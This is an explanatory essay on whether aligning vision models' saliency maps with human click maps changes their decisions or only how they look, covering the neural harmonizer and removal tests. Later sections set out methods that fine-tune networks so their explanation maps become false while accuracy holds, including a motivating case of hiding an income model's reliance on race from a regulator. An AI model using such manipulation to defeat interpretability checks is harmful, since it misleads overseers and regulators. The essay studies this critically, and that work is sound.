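# Does aligning saliency maps change how a vision model decides, or only how its decisions look?

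## What it means to align a saliency map, and what would count as a changed strategy

A saliency map scores each region of an image by its importance to a neural network's output. Researchers usually compute one after training to check what the network responds to. Some use the map during training, penalising the network when its map differs from a target map. The target is often a human importance map, which records the regions that people clicked on, looked at or outlined as needed for the task. These researchers hope that a network whose map resembles a human one will also recognise objects from the features people use.

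A network that has to label a photograph of a gull over the sea as "waterbird" or "landbird" could use the bird or the water behind it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset for this task, Waterbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of water or land. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), a later paper that uses the same data. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. So a network could get about 95% of its training pictures right without using the bird. The water is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The gull's bill and webbed feet are diagnostic features, parts of the image that people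 use to tell which category the object belongs to.

### From pixels to scores, and from scores to maps

To the network, the photograph is an array of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the standard convolutional design. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the output of the layer below and sets negative responses to zero. Many layers then keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. Early filters respond to edges and colours, later ones to larger parts such as a bird's legs. The last layers combine these responses into one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

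$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}$$

Scores of 2 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird" become probabilities of about 88% and 12%. Training adjusts the filters step by step so that the true label gets a higher probability.

The simplest saliency map is the input gradient, the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it for small changes to a given image, and the derivatives are that function's weights. If a pixel's derivative is large, a small change to that pixel changes the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative and keep the largest across the three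 colour channels, which gives one number per pixel after a single backward pass through the network.

Suppose a toy version of the bird classifier reduces each picture to two numbers. The first, *b*, is +1 when the bird's pixels look like a waterbird and −1 when they look like a landbird. The second, *w*, is +1 for water in the background and −1 for land. The network computes the score *S* = *b* + 2*w* and answers "waterbird" whenever *S* is above zero. The gull on the sea scores 3. The derivative of *S* is 1 with respect to *b* and 2 with respect to *w*, so if we count each region as a single cell, the input gradient puts a third of its weight on the gull and two thirds on the water.

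Grad-CAM takes its gradients at a different place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of small grids called feature maps. One grid might respond to bills, another to ripples. For each grid *A^k* they average the derivative of the class score over all grid positions, which gives a weight α_k. The map is the weighted sum of the grids with negative values cut off:

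$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, so it can show that the gull region matters but can hardly show whether the bill or the feet do. However, it separates classes better than pixel-level gradient pictures, which they say look almost the same for two different classes in one photograph.

Zeiler and Fergus make an occlusion map by sliding a grey square across the picture and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. If the probability falls, the covered region mattered. The map measures the effect of a real, sizeable change to the picture, whereas a gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal one. The method uses no derivatives, but it requires running the network once for each position of the square.

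### The alignment loss

Most alignment training fits one formula, which Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give in nearly this form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(M(f,x),\, T\big)$$

The task loss is small when the network *f* gives picture *x* its correct label *y*. The alignment loss *D* is small when the network's saliency map *M* is close to the target map *T*. The weight λ sets how much the alignment loss counts relative to the task loss, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

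There are many choices for *D*. One is the total importance that falls outside the target region, which is two thirds for the toy network. Another is one minus the cosine similarity between the two maps, which is about 0.55. For the toy network, both reach zero only when no importance is left on the water. There are fewer choices for *M*, because optimisation requires calculating how a small change in the network's weights would alter the map. Researchers therefore mostly use differentiable maps, such as the input gradient or Grad-CAM.

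The target may also be flawed. An outline of the whole gull is easy to collect, but it gives tail feathers and bill equal weight, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that such outlines can be noisy, incomplete or too coarse. More importantly, the formula has no term for what the network would answer if the sea were removed. The alignment loss constrains the map, so it can affect the answer only through whatever connection the map has with the rest of the network.

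### Decision strategy, plausibility and faithfulness

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, treat every network as a decision rule that relates inputs to outputs. Very different rules can give the same answers on familiar data. "Call it a waterbird if the background is water" and "call it a waterbird if it has webbed feet" agree on about 95% of the Waterbirds training pictures, so a high average score on pictures of the same mix does not show which rule a network has learned. Finding out requires a separate score on pictures that break the link between bird and background, because they are too rare in that mix to change the average much.

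A network's decision strategy is the set of input features its predictions depend on, over the range of inputs it may meet. We can test this without a saliency map. Changing the gull while keeping the sea shows whether the gull matters, and keeping the gull but replacing the sea with a bamboo forest shows whether the sea does. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup of pictures where the network does worst, summarizes such a test in one number. For a network that relies on the background, the worst group will be waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

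The definition of a strategy includes a range of inputs, which someone has to choose. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training picture may still have different strategies, because their outputs differ on new photographs of gulls in forests. Whether they also differ on pure noise matters much less for a bird classifier.

Plausibility and faithfulness, by contrast, are properties of maps. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. These definitions carry over to vision, where a saliency map is plausible if it highlights what people consider important and faithful if it highlights what the prediction depends on. A map that highlights the gull is plausible, but it is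 faithful only if the network's prediction depends on the gull.

Looking at a saliency map cannot show what the network relies on. Suppose the map for a photo of a gull highlights the water. Either the network relies on the water and the map is right, or the network relies on the gull and the method that drew the map has failed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, point out that a person inspecting an odd map cannot tell these cases apart. A map that highlights the gull is riskier, because it looks like success even if the network relies on the water. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement and human labels kept out of any test of faithfulness. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give a similar example in *RISE*. If a network recognises a car by the road, comparing the map with a human-drawn box around the car penalises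 a map that correctly highlights the road.

### What alignment training can do to the network

If a map remained faithful throughout training, shifting it onto the gull would also shift the network's reliance onto the gull. This is the reasoning behind alignment training, and it depends mostly on the map staying faithful. An optimiser can lower the alignment loss either by changing what the predictions depend on or by making the map less faithful to them.

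Both are easy to produce in the toy model. One retrained network could score pictures by 2*b* + *w*, which gives the bird twice the weight of the background. Another could keep the old formula but replace *w* with a step-like function *s*(*w*), so that *S* = *b* + 2*s*(*w*). The function *s* is −1 for *w* below −½, +1 for *w* above ½, and a straight line in between. Real backgrounds have *w* = −1 or +1, where the derivative of *s* is zero.

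| | Before alignment: *b* + 2*w* | Reliance moves to the bird: 2*b* + *w* | Only the map changes: *b* + 2*s*(*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waterbird on land | −1 (wrong) | 1 | −1 (wrong) |
| Landbird on water | 1 (wrong) | −1 | 1 (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Share of the input gradient on the bird | 1/3 | 2/3 | all of it |

The network with the step makes the same mistakes as before and has the most plausible map of the three. A training run that looked only at the alignment loss would prefer it. A toy with two numbers does not tell us how readily a real network ends up in this state, but it does show that the formula leaves the door open. (People have also falsified the maps of real networks on purpose.)

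The network's behaviour may also really change, and even improve on waterbirds on land, for a reason unrelated to what the human maps contain. This possibility is easier to overlook because the results look good. A penalty on the input gradient can limit how sharply the score reacts to pixels in general, which might weaken a shortcut whatever the target map shows. Such a network could have exactly the scores in the middle column, and no test on the finished network would reveal that the content of the human maps made no difference.

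A second training run with control maps can show whether the human content of the maps matters. The control can be a random map, a human map taken from another photograph, or a map that deliberately marks irrelevant regions. If the network trained on control maps improves just as much, the human content did not cause the improvement. Shuffled human maps are a weaker control than they appear, because people's maps lean towards the middle of the picture, and a map from another bird photograph may still partly cover the bird. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) note this central tendency in a large set of human click maps in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky and colleagues propose training towards intentionally uninformative or implausible maps, to see how far a map's appearance can diverge from the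 network's behaviour.

### Hiding, revealing, and whose map sets the order

A removal test changes chosen regions of the picture and measures the effect on the prediction. One version hides a region, such as a gull, to check whether the network still predicts "waterbird". The other shows only the gull on a blank background to check whether it is enough for that prediction. A network that can use either the bird or the background keeps its prediction in both tests, so the hiding test alone would suggest that the bird plays no part. A network that needs both cues fails both tests.

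Tests usually hide or reveal the picture in steps, and Petsiuk and colleagues use the network's own saliency map to set the order. Their deletion score tracks the class probability as pixels are removed, most important first, and a steep fall indicates a better map. Their insertion score adds pixels in the same order, and a steep rise indicates a better map. Other researchers also delete the least important pixels first, expecting little change. All of these tests measure faithfulness, meaning whether the map ranks pixels by their effect on the network's behaviour.

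Alternatively, a human map can set the order of removal. The gull goes first whatever the network's own map looks like, and the fall in the score measures how much the network relies on the region people chose. This does not break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human labels, because the test evaluates the network rather than a map.

The three toy networks show how much hangs on this choice. Let hiding a region set its number to zero, start from the gull on the sea, and hide the two regions one after the other:

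| Score at each step | Before alignment | Reliance moves to the bird | Only the map changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own map sets the order | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 0 |
| Human map sets the order | 3, 2, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 0 |

When each network's own map sets the order in which pixels are altered, the original network and the one that switched to the bird produce the same curve. Both maps are faithful, since the first correctly ranks the water highest and the second correctly ranks the gull highest. Only the network whose strategy never changed produces a different curve, because its altered map now ranks the regions wrongly. When the human map sets the order, the network that switched to the bird produces a different curve, and the one with the altered map is indistinguishable from the original. A fixed order gives every network the same altered pictures, so any difference in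 the scores must come from how the networks respond to them. When each network's map sets the order, the pictures differ too, and a change in the curve may come from either source.

The results are harder to interpret with real pictures, mainly because the network's training may not have included anything like the grey hole left where the gull was. Even a clean test that follows a human ordering shows only that the network relies on a region. Fel and colleagues distinguish *where* the important features are from *how* an observer uses them. For example, two networks might both need the gull, one for its bill and feet and the other for its white plumage. Their test partly addresses the *how*. It gradually reveals pixels to people and networks in the order of a human map, and compares how quickly each reaches a correct answer from the visible part.

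## ImageNet networks trained to match human click maps

The test with gradually revealed pixels is part of a larger project by Fel and colleagues, who measured how closely the saliency maps of 84 networks match human ones and then trained four networks with an alignment loss they call the neural harmonizer. The pictures come from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs and a smaller validation set, in 1,000 categories. Fel and colleagues examined the networks' answers as well as their maps, so the project offers some evidence on whether the networks' strategies changed along with the maps.

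### Maps from two clicking games

The human maps come from two online games. The first, Clicktionary, which *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) introduced, pairs two players. One, the teacher, sees a photograph and brushes over the parts that seem most useful for recognising the object. Those parts appear on the other player's blank canvas, and that player tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The designers set the brush's rules so that teachers would reveal as little of the object as possible. A game has 110 rounds and takes about 20 minutes. Clicktionary worked well for a few hundred pictures, but pairing players was too difficult to do for many more.

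ClickMe, described in *Learning what and where to attend* (2018), avoids this by replacing the second player with a neural network. After a first click, the cursor uncovers 14-by-14-pixel squares wherever the player moves it, and the network tries to recognise the object from the uncovered parts. A random timer could have ended the rounds instead, but a partner makes the game more fun and discourages players from clicking anywhere they like. Players don't seem to have adapted their clicks much to what helps the network, because ClickMe maps correlate strongly with maps from Clicktionary, where the partner was human.

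Fel and colleagues use 200 Clicktionary maps and 196,499 ClickMe maps. Each pixel's value is the probability that a participant clicked it. Participants mostly click on the faces of animals and the working parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel, rather than the surroundings. They agree only moderately, with a correlation of 0.66 between the average maps from two random halves of an image's participants. The maps also record what people *believe* will help a partner, which may differ from what they use themselves to recognise something at a glance.

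### More accurate networks had less human maps

Fel and colleagues compare a network with people by computing the rank correlation between its input gradient for each picture and the ClickMe map. The correlation is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They divide the result by 0.66, so a score of 100% means that the network agrees with people as closely as people agree with each other.

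The best ordinary network, DenseNet121, scored far lower, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121 on ImageNet, the maps became less human-like as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate network in the set, labelled 85.8% of the pictures correctly but scored 22%, the same as BagNet33, which labelled only 63% correctly.

Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than a simple control. For this control, Fel and colleagues averaged all the ClickMe maps into one, which is roughly a blob in the middle, and used it as the prediction for every picture. Part of any match therefore comes from the tendency of human maps to centre on the middle of the picture. But the averaged map must have scored below 38%, since half of the networks beat it, so this tendency can explain only a limited part of a much higher score.

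### The loss, term by term

The neural harmonizer adds one term to ordinary training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big\| \big(z(P_i(g))\big)^{+} - \big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^{+} \Big\|_2 \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

Here *g* is the network's input gradient for a picture, φ is the click map for that picture, and the θ_j are the network's weights. The cross-entropy, L_CE, is the usual task loss. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label, so it is about 0.13 for a probability of 88% and 2.1 for a probability of 12%. The last term, also standard, discourages large weights. Pictures without a click map contribute nothing to the alignment term.

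*P_i* is level *i* of a Gaussian pyramid. Level 1 is the map itself, and each further level is a blurred, smaller copy of the previous one. Click maps are imprecise because a player who brushes over a gull's bill also uncovers some sky. Comparing single pixels would penalise the network for this imprecision, but on the coarser levels, two maps match if they highlight roughly the same place.

The function *z* standardises a map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes click probabilities and derivatives comparable, since they are on different scales. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, so only regions of above-average importance count.

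Suppose a picture of a gull has four regions: head, body, sea and sky. People click on them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0, while the network's gradients are 0, 0.001, 0.003 and 0. Standardising each map and setting its negative values to zero gives (1.63, 0, 0, 0) for the human map and (0, 0, 1.63, 0) for the network's. The distance between them is 2.31.

Multiplying all the gradients by the same positive number leaves this distance unchanged. The network therefore cannot lower the loss just by shrinking its gradients, which rules out one way a gradient penalty could work without using information from humans. Adding a constant to every region also leaves the distance unchanged, so a network that matches the human map perfectly may still rely somewhat on the background. For example, gradients of 0.012, 0.006, 0.003 and 0.003 give an alignment loss of zero, although a quarter of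 the total gradient lies on the sea and the sky.

*Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's doctoral thesis (2025), proves that if two networks have identical maps at every possible input, their outputs differ at most by a constant. This might seem to imply that aligning maps also aligns decisions. The theorem covers the input gradient, occlusion maps and two other common methods. It holds for the gradient because two functions with the same slope everywhere can differ only in height.

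The difficulty is that the theorem is about "every possible input". Two versions of the toy bird classifier, *S* = *b* + 2*s*(*w*), which uses the water through a step function, and *S* = *b*, which ignores the water, have the same gradient on all four kinds of toy picture, but the version with the step gets waterbirds on land wrong. Their gradients differ only for backgrounds halfway between land and water, which never appear in the toy pictures. The harmonizer matches maps only approximately, on fewer than 200,000 photographs, and only where importance is above average. So the theorem is correct, but we can't use it to determine what a harmonized network relies on.

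### A much better map, and somewhat better accuracy

Fel and colleagues harmonized three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and represents each patch using information from all the others. The transformer's match with human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, or from a raw correlation of about 0.19 to about 0.48. They trained on ClickMe maps from ImageNet's training set and measured the match on its validation set, so the network must have learned something about where people click in pictures it had not seen. Its score is also far higher than the blob in the middle can reach.

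The transformer's accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4 percentage points at the same time. The convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly, while EfficientNetB0 gained a lot in map similarity but very little in accuracy. Harmonized networks' maps also became more similar to the Clicktionary maps, which come from different players and pictures.

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, a follow-up with several of the same authors, list these four networks along with ten later ones:

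| Harmonized network | ImageNet accuracy | Match with ClickMe maps |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ResNet50 | 77.2% | 45.0% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.5% | 52.3% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B16) | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| ConvNext Tiny, six versions | 75.4–75.9% | 71.1–74.5% |
| MaxViT Tiny, four versions | 78.1–78.6% | 45.3–59.0% |

The four versions of MaxViT, another transformer, differ in the weight of the alignment term. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 increased the match with human maps by almost 14 points and cost half a point of accuracy. Ordinary accuracy therefore says very little about what happens to the strategy when the map moves. (Other researchers have used a similar loss with deliberately false targets, and their networks also kept most of their accuracy.)

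It is unclear how much of the transformer's 4 extra points comes from the human maps. Fel and colleagues compared their networks with ordinary ones that used the developers' published weights, but they trained their own with a different recipe, which flipped pictures, blended pairs of them (mixup) and softened the labels. They checked that ResNet50 and VGG16 reach their published accuracy when trained on this recipe without the alignment term, but they report no such check for the transformer. Transformers are known to be sensitive to the training recipe, so I would not put much weight on the 4 points. Linsley and colleagues later trained a transformer and three other networks on the recipe without the full harmonizer, but did not report their results separately.

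The blob in the middle is a control for the *measurement*, and nobody trained a network towards it. Fel and colleagues also didn't train a network towards random maps or click maps from other pictures. Training such a control is feasible. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) tuned one vision transformer on records of where people look and another on the same records shuffled between pictures. The first matched human gaze better on all five measures, but this compares the networks' maps, not their answers. It is still unknown whether the harmonizer would also improve networks' answers if it used shuffled click maps.

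### Recognising an animal from a few pixels

The best evidence that harmonizing changed more than the saliency maps comes from the experiment with revealed pixels. Fel and colleagues recruited 199 people through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, showed them the 200 Clicktionary pictures, and asked whether each picture contained an animal. Half of the pictures show animals (border collies, horses, great white sharks, bald eagles and panthers) and half show vehicles (trailer trucks, sports cars, speedboats, airliners and school buses).

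Each picture was grey and mostly hidden. A program started at the pixel that Clicktionary players had found most important and grew a connected region outwards from it, preferring other important pixels. The region covered between 1% and 100% of the pixels that anyone had clicked. A scrambled version of the picture filled the rest, keeping the original's mix of coarse and fine detail but destroying all shapes. The program also moved the revealed region to the centre so that its position gave no clues.

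Each trial began with a cross for the participant to look at. The picture then appeared for 400 milliseconds, and the participant had another 150 to press a key, for a total of 550 (the appendix gives 650). Fel and colleagues kept the time short to capture the first, fast sweep of visual processing, because most current networks also process a picture in a single forward pass. No participant saw the same picture twice.

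The networks received the same pictures, with no special training for the task. Fel and colleagues counted a network's answer as "animal" if the most probable of its 1,000 categories was an animal. For both people and networks, they divided the accuracy at each level by the accuracy on intact pictures. The resulting curve shows how quickly an observer approaches its own best performance as more of the important pixels become visible.

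Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones again tended to have less human-like curves. BagNet33, which scores 63% on ImageNet, had the most human-like curve. The ordinary vision transformer needed more of the important pixels than people did to reach the same relative accuracy. The harmonized transformer's curve was much closer to the human one, even though its loss does not reward correct answers on partly hidden images.

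This result is hard to explain if only the map changed. In the toy example, the network with the hidden step gave exactly the same answers as the original whenever a human map set the order of the pixels. The harmonized transformer's answers do differ from the ordinary one's, and in the direction we would hope for. But the doubt about the training recipe applies here too. For example, mixup by itself might make a network more tolerant of strange surroundings. Without a transformer trained on the same recipe but without human maps, we cannot separate the two effects.

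Even with a perfect baseline, the experiment would show only that the important pixels are enough for the network, not that it has stopped using the rest. If we show the three toy networks the gull with the background set to zero, their scores are 1, 2 and 1, so all three correctly answer "waterbird". But two of them would call the same gull a landbird if there were a forest behind it. Fel and colleagues did not swap in a misleading background, hide the object or measure worst-group accuracy.

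The task is also coarse. A network that mistakes a shark for a panther still answers correctly, because both are animals. It might recognize an animal from fur, eyes or the absence of straight edges. The curve therefore reveals much more about how much of the important region an observer needs than about which details in that region it uses.

Correlations in the appendix help show whether a network with a human-like map also tends to decide like a person. Across the ordinary networks, the match with ClickMe maps correlated with the match between decision curves at 0.51. For Clicktionary maps the correlation was only 0.21 and not statistically significant, even though these maps had determined which pixels to reveal. Including the harmonized networks raised the two correlations to 0.68 and 0.53. A human-like map is therefore a fairly weak sign of human-like decisions in ordinary networks,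 and the stronger correlations depend on a few harmonized networks that had both human-like maps and human-like decisions.

Another result in the appendix, from a different kind of map available for transformers, is harder to interpret. This map follows the attention weights through the layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the output. Its correlation with human clicks was 0.393 for the ordinary transformer and 0.38 for the harmonized one, so the training had practically no effect on it. Fel and colleagues conclude that the harmonizer changes how the transformer combines information into a decision, not where it directs its attention. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the training had mainly changed the one map it was designed to change. Only tests of the network's answers can distinguish between these explanations.

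### Attacks, neurons and other later tests

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture, computed to make a network give a wrong answer. Linsley and colleagues attacked 283 networks, including the 14 harmonized ones, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, searching for the smallest change that worked in each case. They then measured how large these changes were and checked whether they fell on the parts of the picture that people click.

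The size of the change needed to flip a network's answer is a measure of behaviour. Harmonizing increased the average size to 14.7 for ResNet50. A ResNet50 trained specifically to resist such changes reached 24.0, but the harmonized one was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. However, a network can resist small changes while relying on the wrong thing. For example, one that recognises gulls by a large expanse of sea might be difficult to fool with tiny changes to pixels.

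The location of the changes seems more relevant to strategy. On a picture of a monkey, the attack on a harmonized network distorts the face and leaves the rest almost untouched, while attacks on other networks alter the surroundings at least as much as the animal. Across the 1,000 pictures, attacks on harmonized networks overlapped with the click maps more than attacks on any other network did. But this is nearly the same measurement as the saliency map. Each of the attack's three steps follows the derivative of the network's output with respect to the pixels. Training had already pushed that derivative towards the click maps, so the attacks were almost bound to change the pixels people had clicked. Those changes do flip the network's answer, which is more than a map alone can show, but this holds only for small, specially computed changes. The result does not show how the network would classify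 the picture if the monkey's face were hidden.

Other tests examine activity inside the network. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) used recordings from two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. Each monkey had seen 14 pictures, shifted many times so that every part of a picture fell in the neurons' field of view, which gave a map of the parts that excite the neurons. For each of 135 networks, Linsley and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the neurons' responses from the activity in one of the network's layers, and tested it on a picture they had left out. More accurate networks had become worse at predicting the responses, and the units that fitted best in a highly accurate network responded strongly to the background. Six harmonized networks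 predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than the best ordinary network in all three sets of recordings, and explained about 50–60% of the variance.

The loss includes no neural data, so this is good evidence that harmonizing changes a network's internal representations as well as its gradients. It is weaker evidence about decisions, because the linear model can find information about a face in a layer even if the last layers hardly use it. The choice of neurons may also have favoured the harmonized networks, since the researchers who made the recordings had picked areas that respond to faces, and ClickMe players click on the faces of animals. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias, but point out that the same neurons also respond to other objects and that the decline with accuracy appears in three other sets of recordings. They did not test whether networks trained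 on shuffled maps have the same advantage.

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) reports that, on two outside datasets, harmonized networks were on average only slightly more human-like than their baselines. This comparison again concerns representations, not the features that determine a label.

The ClickMe score is still used as a benchmark, but it measures only saliency maps. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) applied it to classifiers built on top of a separate network that compresses the image. The paper had to compute the saliency map differently to keep the compressing network's gradients from dominating it. A network's score may therefore depend on how the map is computed, even though its answers stay the same.

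In his thesis, Fel reports that 1-Lipschitz networks scored as more human-like on the ClickMe benchmark than the harmonized ResNet50, although they were never trained on click maps. These networks, originally developed to resist adversarial perturbations, are designed so that the output never changes by more than the input does. With a suitable loss, the gradient of an ideal 1-Lipschitz network points from an image towards a counterpart in the other class, so following it can turn a handwritten 0 into a 5. Such gradients naturally concentrate on the parts that distinguish the classes. Human-like maps can evidently come from a general constraint on gradients, which makes a high score even harder to interpret and is another reason to want a harmonized network trained on shuffled clicks.

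## ImageNet networks fine-tuned to show false maps

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) trained networks towards meaningless targets, which Fel and colleagues did not do in their work three years later. They wanted to know whether someone could retrain a finished network so that its saliency maps become false while its accuracy stays about the same. Their motivating example is a developer whose income predictor relies on race. Instead of fixing the network, the developer retrains it until the maps no longer show its reliance on race, and then submits it to a regulator.

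### An alignment loss with a false target

Heo and colleagues took three networks already trained on ImageNet (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and trained them further, in very small steps, on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_F$$

Here L_C is the cross-entropy and L_F is a penalty on the saliency map, weighted by λ. The map came from either Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the layers and assigns each position a positive or negative share of it.

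In the simplest version, which they call location fooling, the penalty for one picture is

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\big\| h(w) - m \big\|_2^2$$

where *h*(*w*) is the map for the correct class in a network with weights *w*, *d* is the number of cells in the map, and *m* is a mask. Heo and colleagues set the mask to 1 in a frame around the edge of the picture, a seventh of the width on each side, and to 0 in the middle. The penalty is smallest when the map highlights the frame, whatever the picture shows.

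The location-fooling loss is an alignment loss with the mask as its target. The harmonizer uses a different map and a more elaborate distance, but both methods train the network to keep its labels right while moving its map toward a target. Location fooling counts as fooling only because nobody believes that the frame is what the network relies on.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, trained one set of networks towards human maps and another towards a frame, with the same loss and five runs each. The task was to tell photographs of real, healthy irises from six other kinds, such as printouts, patterned contact lenses and eyes photographed after death. Accuracy was 0.972 with the human maps and 0.977 with the frame, so the human content of the maps brought no advantage on this test. However, the test pictures were of the same seven kinds as the training pictures, and the two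 sets of networks might still behave differently on unfamiliar kinds.

Heo and colleagues also applied location fooling to a small income classifier whose LRP map had given high importance to race and sex. They trained it with a mask that set both to zero. Afterward, the map no longer highlighted them, and accuracy was essentially the same. They describe the result as a disguised bias, but they report no removal test for this network, so it may actually have learned to rely less on race and sex, as someone using the same loss in good faith would hope.

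The other penalties use the original network's maps. Top-k fooling adds up the new map's absolute values at the pixels that originally ranked in the top *k* percent, so the penalty falls as those pixels lose importance, regardless of which pixels gain it. Centre-of-mass fooling rewards the network for moving the centre of its map as far as possible from its original position.

The last version swaps the maps of two classes. For this, Heo and colleagues made composite pictures that each contain an African elephant and a firetruck, in varying positions. With *w*₀ for the original weights, the penalty for one composite is

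$$\frac{1}{2d}\Big( \big\| h_{\text{elephant}}(w) - h_{\text{truck}}(w_0) \big\|_2^2 + \big\| h_{\text{truck}}(w) - h_{\text{elephant}}(w_0) \big\|_2^2 \Big)$$

When the penalty is low, the network's saliency map for "elephant" highlights the firetruck, and its map for "firetruck" highlights the elephant. Heo and colleagues computed the classification loss on ordinary ImageNet pictures and used the composites only for the penalty. They consider this separation the key to keeping the network accurate.

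### How far the maps moved

To measure success, Heo and colleagues set a threshold for each penalty by comparing its values with the look of the maps. They then counted how many of 10,000 validation pictures passed. These are the results for Grad-CAM, with top-1 accuracy (how often the network's first answer is right) in brackets:

| | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | (72.4%) | (76.1%) | (74.4%) |
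| Location | 89.2% (71.5%) | 97.3% (74.2%) | 81.8% (73.7%) |
| Top-k | 96.0% (72.1%) | 99.9% (74.7%) | 98.3% (73.1%) |
| Centre of mass | 81.0% (70.6%) | 67.3% (74.7%) | 72.7% (72.4%) |

Location fooling in ResNet50 succeeded on 97.3% of the pictures and lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. Across all versions, including those that targeted LRP, the drop ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 points. LRP maps were harder to manipulate in some cases. For example, location fooling with LRP in DenseNet121 succeeded on only 26.6% of the pictures.

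The threshold for location fooling is fairly lenient. The frame covers about half of the picture, so a map with a value of one half everywhere would have a penalty of 0.25, and Heo and colleagues count anything up to 0.2 as a success. The example maps they print highlight the frame clearly, but the 97.3% is not the share of perfect matches.

Swapping the saliency maps for "elephant" and "firetruck" worked in only some networks. In VGG19 with LRP, it succeeded on about 95% of 200 new composite images. In ResNet50 with Grad-CAM, the success rates were 76.0% for "elephant" and 87.5% for "firetruck". It failed in DenseNet121, where no rate exceeded 4%. Heo and colleagues suspect that the failure is related to the network's complexity, but add that their threshold for success may be too strict here, since some DenseNet121 maps had visibly changed.

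I find the swap more relevant to human importance maps than the frame. The frame is the same for every picture, so a network can match it without locating anything, whereas a map of where people click depends on where the bird's head is. The swap also depends on location. In the composites, the false map had to highlight the firetruck wherever it stood, and in two of the three networks it mostly did. Evidently, a network that can locate an object can highlight it in the map for a class to which the object is irrelevant, so a network whose map highlights the bird's head may not use the head to decide.

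After the LRP swap, however, VGG19 recognised 39 of the 50 firetrucks in the validation set, down from 47. Heo and colleagues attribute such differences to the small number of pictures, and accuracy on firetrucks rose in some of the other networks. Still, the swap worked best in VGG19, so the network's classification of firetrucks may have changed a little along with the maps.

### Removing pixels in the old order and the new one

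Heo and colleagues used a removal test to check whether the fine-tuned networks had started to use the edges of the pictures, which would make their new maps faithful. They ran the test on DenseNet121 before and after top-k fooling with Grad-CAM.

They removed pixels from 10,000 validation pictures given to both networks and tracked how far the prediction fell. They did this in three orders: most important pixels first according to the original network's map, most important first according to the altered network's map, and random. Their measure, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall up to a given step. It is large if the first pixels removed were the ones the network's prediction depended on.

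When pixels were removed in the order given by the original map, the two networks' predictions fell almost identically, so the altered network still depended on the same pixels as the original. Removing pixels in the new map's order lowered both networks' predictions less than removing them at random, so the new map was a worse guide than random choice to what the altered network used.

The toy bird classifier shows why this pattern points to an unchanged strategy. The original network's map ranks the water first. If we hide the water and then the gull, the original network and the one with the hidden step both score 3, 1, 0. If we follow the altered map and hide the gull first, both score 3, 2, 0, a slower fall than a random order would cause on average. The network that really switched to the bird scores 3, 2, 0 when we hide the water first, so the first comparison would have revealed the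 change.

The most important comparison is between the two networks in the original order. The new map's poor result is less surprising, because top-k fooling pushes the originally most important pixels down the ranking. If the network still relies on those pixels, an order that leaves them until late will do worse than chance.

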